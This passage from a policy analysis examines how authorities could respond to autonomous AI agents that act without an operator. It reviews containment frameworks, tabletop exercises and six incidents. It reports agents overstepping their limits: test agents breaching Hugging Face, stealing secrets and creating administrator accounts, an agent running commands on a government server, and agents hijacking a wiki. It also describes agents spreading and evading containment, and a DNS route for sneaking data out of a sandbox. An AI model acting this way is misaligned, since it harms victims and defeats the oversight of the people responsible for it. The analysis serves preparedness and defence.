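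Authorities would probably need Class 1 measures against the agent in this scenario, because it uses several providers. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that these measures work only if the agent depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated agent might have moved to consumer devices.

The right response also depends on whether the AI is resisting control. For accidents, such as trading systems that react to each other too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset. Against an AI that is resisting control, officials should escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A finding of autonomy would not tell officials which case they faced, because no person directs the AI in either. They could give a resisting AI another chance by resetting too soon,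 or do needless damage by keeping a network shut down for weeks over an accident.

The framework leaves detection and verification to others, and Gruetzemacher argues that the response should work even if both are poor. This is hard to accept, because Gruetzemacher also says Class 2 measures need "extremely high-confidence verification", which may not come quickly. A government that mistook a foreign state's hackers for a rogue agent could black out its own cities, causing the damage the attackers intended.

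Gruetzemacher is more convincing on resilience. If a country has reserves of food and medicine and spare power capacity, a shutdown does less harm, and its leaders can order one sooner. Those reserves would also help after an earthquake or an attack by a foreign state, so the government has reason to pay for them even if it doesn't expect a rogue AI.

### Who would do the work?

Somani and colleagues at RAND recommend what each organisation should do at each stage of an incident, from detection through escalation to containment. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control, and developers to write escalation procedures, practise them and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. These are good recommendations for a company running its own agents, as OpenAI was in July, but much of the plan relies on the developer to raise the alarm and contain the model.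 The team also warns that open models are hard to monitor, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of enough resources before anybody notices.

China's general emergency system explicitly covers AI. Its framework for disasters since the early 2000s has been "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is the set of written emergency plans, and the systems are the institutions, working procedures and laws that put them into effect. An emergency response law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In February 2025 China added AI security to the hazards in its national plan, which also include earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines followed in September, with four levels of severity and instructions for companies that provide generative AI.

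Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare these rules with those of the EU and American states to find gaps. They recommend that China require developers to maintain a frontier safety policy, which commits a company to particular precautions once its models reach certain dangerous abilities. Developers would also have to test for those abilities before registering a model for public use.

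Such a policy could reduce the chance that a dangerous model escapes, but it gives responders little help afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The policy also assumes that a dangerous model has a provider who registers it, and whoever abandoned the agent in this scenario probably registered nothing. The paper's brief suggestions for compute providers are more useful here, because a compute provider can notice a model copying itself across rented machines without knowing who started it.

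| Plan | Developers | Compute providers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Watch for the indicators and agree on responses in advance | No separate role | Watch the same indicators and use the warning levels |
| Somani and colleagues | Write and practise escalation procedures; prepare containment | Share information that helps governments track computing resources | Define loss of control; consider mandatory reporting; coordinate with other countries |
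| Gruetzemacher | Install automatic shutdowns at their own sites | Shut down machines or whole cloud regions | Authorise network and power shutdowns; coordinate them abroad |
| Zhang and colleagues | Maintain safety policies; restrict dangerous models; report incidents | Watch for copying and suspend machines | Require tests before release; receive reports; help providers monitor |

### Exercises with an unknown attacker

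RAND has tested how American officials might react if they didn't know whether a state or a machine was attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people played the president's most senior national security advisers. Seven were current or former senior government leaders, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

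In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
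| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players thought that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed them towards aggressive action. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But players doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, and they wanted to know which systems to disconnect first.

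In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. In all four runs, the players wanted to strike back but weren't sure how, and they wanted a private channel to China set up before the crisis. They also asked for a way to find out quickly where an agent came from and whether its attack was deliberate. Many noted that most of the people with the skills to do this are employed by AI companies.

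The organisers made the exercise too easy in one respect by supplying a reliable answer after a week, when agencies in a real crisis might still disagree. The players never had to decide how much evidence would justify calling off a confrontation with China. The researchers chose to emphasise loss of control when they wrote the scenario, so the results show that experienced people can reach dangerously different decisions from the same facts, but not how likely a loss of control is. The four runs are part of a much larger series, which by Girven's count includes 52 sessions across nine scenarios.

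An April 2025 exercise simulated a loss of control at an AI laboratory, with unclear intelligence and signs of foreign interference. Some participants played the CIA or the State Department, and others China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anybody could write a comprehensive one.

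Members of Congress have practised for an easier case, in which they knew from the start who was attacking. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, members of two House committees took part in an exercise to defend American ports and railways against an AI agent that played the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the agent kept moving to whatever the players had left undefended. The players learned something about setting priorities.

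### How prepared are governments?

The broadest evidence comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 survey of 24 countries by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. Researchers led by two Chinese experts and one from Cambridge scored public documents on 22 topics. About two-thirds of the countries had what the survey calls relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks. Only around 40 percent had such arrangements for responding to incidents and recovering from them, and fewer than 30 percent had them for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises.

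The 40 percent figure is a score based on six items, so it does not measure the share of countries with an emergency plan for AI. Only two of the items covered such plans and exercises with AI scenarios. The others included coordination between agencies and the handling of past incidents, so a country might score fairly well with a general plan that never mentions AI. The survey also does not count secret plans and excludes military uses of AI.

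Australia, one of the 24 countries, found after the Medicare intrusion that a written plan may still not suit an agent acting on its own.

The United States has practised parts of a response. In the two exercises of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, companies, federal agencies and foreign partners worked together on AI security incidents. But a think tank report on American preparedness, CNAS (2025), found that the White House's AI Action Plan left open questions about how the government would carry it out and who would have the authority. The voluntary practices for rogue agents that followed in October 2026 don't settle those questions either.

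### Is an ordinary cyber response enough?

A sceptic could reasonably say that none of this needs a special plan, because a victim takes the same first steps whoever the intruder is, as Hugging Face did. Even Gruetzemacher's stages closely follow the standard American guide to handling computer incidents. A separate AI plan could do harm if responders had to work out whether the intruder was an AI before they knew which plan to use.

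This is right for a single victim in the first few hours. The water company in the scenario should respond exactly as it would to a gang, and a government would be foolish to make it wait.

The argument weakens once the agent has spread. Copies of ordinary malware usually resemble each other, so a security company that has studied one can often recognise the rest. An agent can write different tools for each machine and change them when something blocks it. Skilled hackers do this too, but a gang has a limited number of them, while each copy of an agent can adapt separately. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential against such a system, but warn that these defences may not be enough.

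The argument also doesn't cover decisions that go beyond defence. A company can disconnect a server without knowing who is behind an attack, but a president would need to know that to choose sensibly between confronting China and asking for its help. Disruptive measures fall somewhere in between. Disconnecting a region's network would slow a gang, a state or an AI agent, but it might stop hospitals from working, so officials would need good evidence that a narrower step had failed.

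Responders using ordinary methods also have no reliable way to tell when an ownerless agent is gone, because nobody has a list of the machines it has reached. Police can question a gang and search its machines, and a developer can list the runs it has started. With an ownerless agent, responders would have to keep looking after the attacks stopped, and compute providers would have to keep checking for the same model under new customer names.

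## What the cases show about acting before the cause is known

Nobody is known to have faced an agent without an operator, but people responding to incidents often had to act before they knew whose agent was involved, or that an agent was involved at all. The table lists six of these incidents. It omits the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 because there was no intrusion to explain.

| Incident | First label, and who applied it | Time to the accepted explanation | First authority told | Who could stop the activity | Legal outcome by early December 2026 |
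|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | State-sponsored hacking (Anthropic) | About two months from detection to Anthropic's report | Unnamed authorities, within about ten days | Anthropic | No charges, sanctions or diplomatic attribution announced |
| ARTEX attacks | Abuse of a testing tool (security companies) | Little doubt that people were responsible, but most operators remain unidentified | Not public | Model suppliers and server companies, one operator at a time | No arrests or charges announced |
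| Hugging Face breach | Criminal attack using an AI agent (Hugging Face) | 7 days from containment to the comparison of evidence | Law enforcement, by 16 July | OpenAI; Hugging Face could only protect its own servers | No charges announced; state subpoenas and a lawsuit by California |
| Medicare portal intrusion | "Security vulnerability" (OpenAI) | 97 days from the intrusion to the public explanation | Services Australia, the victim, on 10 September | OpenAI, though the agent had finished | No charges announced; a bill planned for 2027 |
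| German wiki takeover | Spam (the moderator) | 95 days from the first clean-up to OpenAI's confirmation | Unclear; Congress got a vague footnote on 31 August, and the EU's AI Office had a report by 7 September | OpenAI, and perhaps Microsoft as compute provider | No enforcement step announced |
| Philadelphia police tip | Unintended model action (Anthropic) | 81 days from the tip to the warning | Philadelphia police, who had received the tip, on 7 October | Anthropic | No criminal investigation announced |

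### Where the time went

The intervals start from different events, so they don't show which investigators were fastest. In the Medicare intrusion, 54 of the 97 days passed before anybody knew there was something to explain, compared with 72 of the 81 days in Philadelphia.

In both cases, the developer could see the cause as soon as it read the right records, so the time during which the cause was unsettled was much shorter than the total delay. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that investigated a known intrusion for days without knowing whose agent was responsible.

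The 95-day figure for the wiki depends on what counts as discovery. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the edits as undetected until late August, but the moderator had been deleting them since 2 June without realising that they came from OpenAI's agents. Counting from the researchers' discovery would cut the figure to about a week or two.

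The first description of an incident was more accurate when it came from somebody who could read the agent's instructions. Anthropic could see people approving GTG-1002's attacks, while Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator had to guess from what the agents left behind. The Medicare email is a partial exception, because OpenAI said its own model had gained access but described the incident as a "security vulnerability".

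Officials can also repeat a wrong label. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) records that Australia's prime minister called the event a hack two weeks after the email, and that by November his media release was describing "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites". Between those two statements, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent might simply have followed the site's directions. If so, a possible referral to the federal police was based on a badly configured website. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

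The emails tabled in November make that innocent explanation less likely. According to Information Age, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model ran commands on the server and created a test file there, which goes well beyond opening a page. But the lack of a login could still matter in court, because the Australian offence covers only data behind an access control.

Six cases are too few to show how often first labels are wrong, and they include only incidents that came to light. If a victim blames criminals and the developer never searches its records, the incident remains an unsolved hacking case.

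No authority has announced a prosecution of anyone for the activity in any of the six cases, including the two in which people chose the targets. So far, anonymity and distance have protected suspects at least as well as a finding of autonomy could. No government office is known to have stopped the activity in any of these cases.

### Steps that are right under either finding

A victim should contain the intrusion, preserve the evidence, change exposed credentials and warn anyone else who may be affected. These steps limit the damage whether the intrusion comes from a gang, a spy or a stray test. CISA likewise recommends defending against agent-driven attacks by patching software, limiting what is exposed to the internet and giving each account only the permissions it needs.

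Waiting to contain an intrusion is too risky when the victim can't yet tell whether the intruder is a human team or an AI agent that may gain privileged access within three hours. The objection to immediate containment comes from spy cases, where investigators sometimes watch an intruder quietly for a while because throwing them out of one machine warns them to hide on another. That makes some sense against a patient human team. Constantin reports that the FBI now wants organisations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments. This is sensible, since staff can reconnect a server but may never recover a payment.

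Containment has to cover every route out. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how the security company Check Point tested the environment in which ChatGPT runs code in early 2026. The environment blocked ordinary outgoing web traffic but allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Check Point showed that someone could use those lookups to smuggle out stolen data and send commands back. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

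Preserving evidence can conflict with a quick repair. The victim should copy a compromised machine's disk and memory before rebuilding it, if the copying won't leave the intruder connected. OpenAI says that when it found that an intruder had taken over Artifactory on 5 July, it took the server offline and preserved its storage. That protected the evidence before staff understood what the agents were doing.

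Organisations also need to keep their logs for longer than these incidents took to surface. An agency that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no record of the Medicare intrusion when OpenAI's email arrived 83 days later. In a 2021 memo, the White House told US federal agencies to keep most logs searchable for a year, which would have been long enough for every case in the table.

A warning about a break-in need not name a culprit. Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens, and said it had found no tampering with public models and had checked that its published software was clean. Users could act on that without knowing who had broken in. Blaming a gang or a state adds little that users can act on, and the victim may have to retract the accusation.

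### Steps that depend on the finding

A government has to name a culprit before it can bring indictments or impose sanctions. If it names another state, it can't easily withdraw the accusation, and that state may retaliate before anyone corrects a mistake. In RAND's exercise, players who suspected China was responsible wanted to confront it, while those who suspected a rogue AI agent wanted China's help.

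To ask a developer to stop an agent, officials need only a reasonable suspicion that the agent belongs to that developer. An order can take away a service that customers rely on, and officials need a legal basis to issue one. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, that basis could depend on whether the model was pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. Officials should ask first, since most developers would probably want to stop an agent that was attacking strangers.

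OpenAI's plans since July would help a request reach somebody who can act on it. The company is listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including getting around another company's security controls. It also plans to specify who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It needs such rules even without an outside request, because its on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert on 27 June.

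### How sure is sure enough?

An example with invented numbers shows why some steps need so much more evidence than others. Suppose officials are investigating an intrusion that could be an autonomous operation, the work of a foreign state or an ordinary crime. Asking developers to search their records costs 1 unit. If an agent acted alone, the question leads to its shutdown and avoids 100 units of harm. With a probability *q* that an agent acted alone, asking is worthwhile if

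100*q* > 1

which means that *q* only has to be above 1 percent.

Naming the state gains 20 units if it is responsible, perhaps because allies help to deter the next attack. If it isn't, the accusation costs 100. With a probability *p* that the state is responsible, naming it is worthwhile if

20*p* > 100(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be above 83 percent.

Both calculations compare acting now with never acting. In practice, officials can often wait for better evidence. Suppose that a wait would reveal the truth, after which they could still act. Let *L* be the extra harm from waiting if their suspicion is right, and *W* the cost of acting on a suspicion that is wrong. Acting now is better than waiting if the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds

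*W* / (*W* + *L*)

*W* is 1 for asking developers and 100 for naming the state.

| Extra harm from waiting if the suspicion is right | Ask developers now if the chance of an agent acting alone is above | Name the state now if the chance that it is responsible is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 17% | 95% |
| 20 | 5% | 83% |
| 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 20% |

If waiting does little harm, officials should be almost certain before they accuse a state, and the 83 percent threshold is too low. That threshold is right only when waiting would lose the whole gain of 20. An urgent threat lowers the threshold only if naming the state would reduce the harm. A public accusation doesn't disconnect a server, so an attack in progress is usually a poor reason to rush the accusation.

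Delay matters much more for the question put to developers. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Even a one-day delay can therefore add a lot of harm.

The assumption that waiting reveals the truth is also wrong more often for this question. Hugging Face got its answer partly because the agents happened to attack OpenAI as well. If the evidence is in a developer's records and nobody asks for it, waiting may reveal nothing. In that case, the original 1 percent threshold is a better guide than the higher figures in the table.

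Asking developers can also prevent a false accusation. Suppose officials start with a 60 percent chance that the state is responsible, 20 percent for criminals and 20 percent for an agent acting alone. They ask every major developer to search for a responsible agent, and if there is one, the search has a 90 percent chance of finding it. If one developer recognises its agent, officials no longer have grounds to accuse the state. If no developer finds anything, the chance of an agent acting alone falls to about 2 percent and the chance that the state is responsible rises to 73 percent.

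That is still below 83 percent, because the developers' answers don't rule out criminals. Their answers would be even less informative if the agent were open-weight, since it may run on machines that no developer can see.

### Hunting for a culprit, or missing one

Police may look for a culprit while an agent is still running. OpenAI's agents kept running for almost a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

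The opposite mistake is to treat a crime as a malfunction and let the culprits escape. None of the cases above is known to involve this mistake, but it would be hard to spot, because people stop looking for suspects once they accept that there aren't any. An employee who misused an agent could blame the model. A criminal could make an attack look like a test that had gone wrong. The FBI warned in December that attackers may put reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan" in the label their software sends to a website.

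The evidence of a crime can also be as little as one typed sentence. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a tool that needs little from a person beyond an initial objective. That sentence may be all that distinguishes a robbery from an accident, and it may be stored on a rented server that disappears within days. If police stood down on a developer's word and learned ten days later that the developer was wrong, much of the evidence would be gone.

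Looking for a culprit too long does more harm at first, because the agent can keep doing damage in the meantime, while missing a crime does more harm later, because the criminals are free to attack again. The precautions against these mistakes don't conflict, since someone can contact the developers while the police secure the evidence. US officials can require communications and cloud providers to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without a court order. Members of the Budapest Convention must have similar powers and can ask each other to use them.

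### Police and developers working at once

A parallel response would put both tasks under one coordinator from the first day. The victim would report once. The coordinator would send developers and compute providers the times of the attack, the network addresses and any distinctive file names, and ask them to check their records for matches. Meanwhile, police would open a file and tell providers to preserve data. If a developer recognised its agent, it would stop the run immediately, and police would keep their file open until somebody had checked the explanation.

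A parallel response might have shortened the Hugging Face case by several days. If Hugging Face had already noticed the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence, an official could have sent that name to OpenAI on 16 July, and staff might have stopped the agents before they took over more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. A parallel response would not have helped with the Medicare intrusion or the police tip in the summer, because neither victim knew it had anything to report.

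The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted systems for sharing threat and incident information second in importance among AI security priorities. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and built the tests in which Claude broke into outside systems. The paper discloses this commercial interest, and the July case still supports its recommendation to improve information sharing.

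A coordinator could easily question developers too often. Thousands of copies of ARTEX are online, and developers can't investigate every intrusion by hand. With the invented costs above, a thousand questions would be worth asking if ten of them led to a stray agent that somebody could stop. Matching times and addresses automatically would make each question take less work to answer. The coordinator should also start with developers who are running hacking or web-research tests, if it can identify them.

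#### Keeping evidence usable

When engineers try to stop an agent, they change the systems that investigators need to examine. After the July breach, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and rebuilt a whole cluster, which was a reasonable way to remove the agents. In a parallel response, the developer would first copy the important machines, record a digital fingerprint of each copy and give a set to the coordinator. A court could then check that nobody had altered the copies.

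Lawyers can make sharing information harder. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, assisted its outside counsel. Companies often arrange investigations this way, partly because legal privilege may protect the experts' analysis from disclosure in a lawsuit. The privilege doesn't normally cover the underlying logs, so a coordinator should ask for those instead of waiting for a report.

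In the United States, if officials tell a company to search its customers' accounts, a court may treat the company as acting for the government, and could exclude what the company finds if there was no warrant. A company's records of its own tests don't raise the same concern. The coordinator should therefore ask developers to begin with their tests and training runs, the source of the agents in all four autonomous cases above. Police can seek a warrant for customers' conversations if the first search finds nothing.

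#### A developer who is both helper and suspect

PM&C notes that developers have the best view of their models' behaviour, and wants cooperation with them to be paired with accountability. The review suggests that Australia explore exchanging staff with AI companies. These exchanges would teach officials whom to call and how to read a transcript, but some officials might end up investigating colleagues or a future employer.

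A developer may prefer a finding of autonomy because it makes criminal intent hard to prove. SANS Internet Storm Center also pointed to a commercial motive. It recommended treating OpenAI's July account as marketing until somebody corroborated it, because a story about a model that escapes and hacks another company also advertises the model's capabilities. That suspicion was reasonable at the time, although much of the account has since been corroborated.

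The scope of an outside review also matters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the June alert and the shutdown that began on 19 July, so the reviewers could assess the agents' conduct much more fully than the company's.

A developer should hand over the agent's original instructions and raw transcripts before explaining them, so that it can't choose which records investigators see.

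A serious argument against involving police so early is that a company's lawyers may tell engineers to say nothing while detectives are listening, and an hour of silence could do more harm than a prosecution could remedy. The best answer is a narrow protection under which a prompt statement such as "that agent is ours and we have stopped it" could not be used to prove the company's liability, but the logs and instructions should remain available to investigators and courts. This would encourage companies to respond quickly without giving them immunity for careless testing.

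#### Who can say that the matter is settled?

So far, companies have mostly determined the cause themselves. OpenAI and Hugging Face agreed on 20 July whose agents were responsible, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police. Even if it did, American prosecutors could still bring charges, since they don't need the victim's agreement.

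The Record noted that OpenAI and Hugging Face gave materially different accounts of the break-in. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Both accounts turned out to describe parts of the same attack. An early finding about whose agent it was can be right even when the explanation of how it got in is still incomplete, so a coordinator should announce the two separately.

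A finding of autonomy might not rule out a crime. OpenAI's agents had kept stolen credentials in publicly accessible storage, and may have exposed part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet. There is no public evidence that criminals exploited either. If they had, people would have directed a second intrusion after the agents carried out the first on their own, and police would have been wrong to close the case once they had explained the first.

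The coordinator could make a provisional finding as soon as the victim's logs matched a developer's records. That finding would be enough to redirect the emergency work and stop officials from accusing anybody else. A final finding should wait until someone outside the company has read the agent's instructions and checked whether a person used what the agent left behind. The police could then close their file or name a suspect.

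Somebody would need the authority to do this. Australia already has a National Cyber Security Coordinator, who could do so if agencies reported such incidents on the first day instead of the ninth. In the United States, PPD-41 provides for a coordinating group only for significant incidents, and a breach like Hugging Face's might not look significant until someone identified the agent. The coordinator should therefore be able to start with a small team and one credible report.
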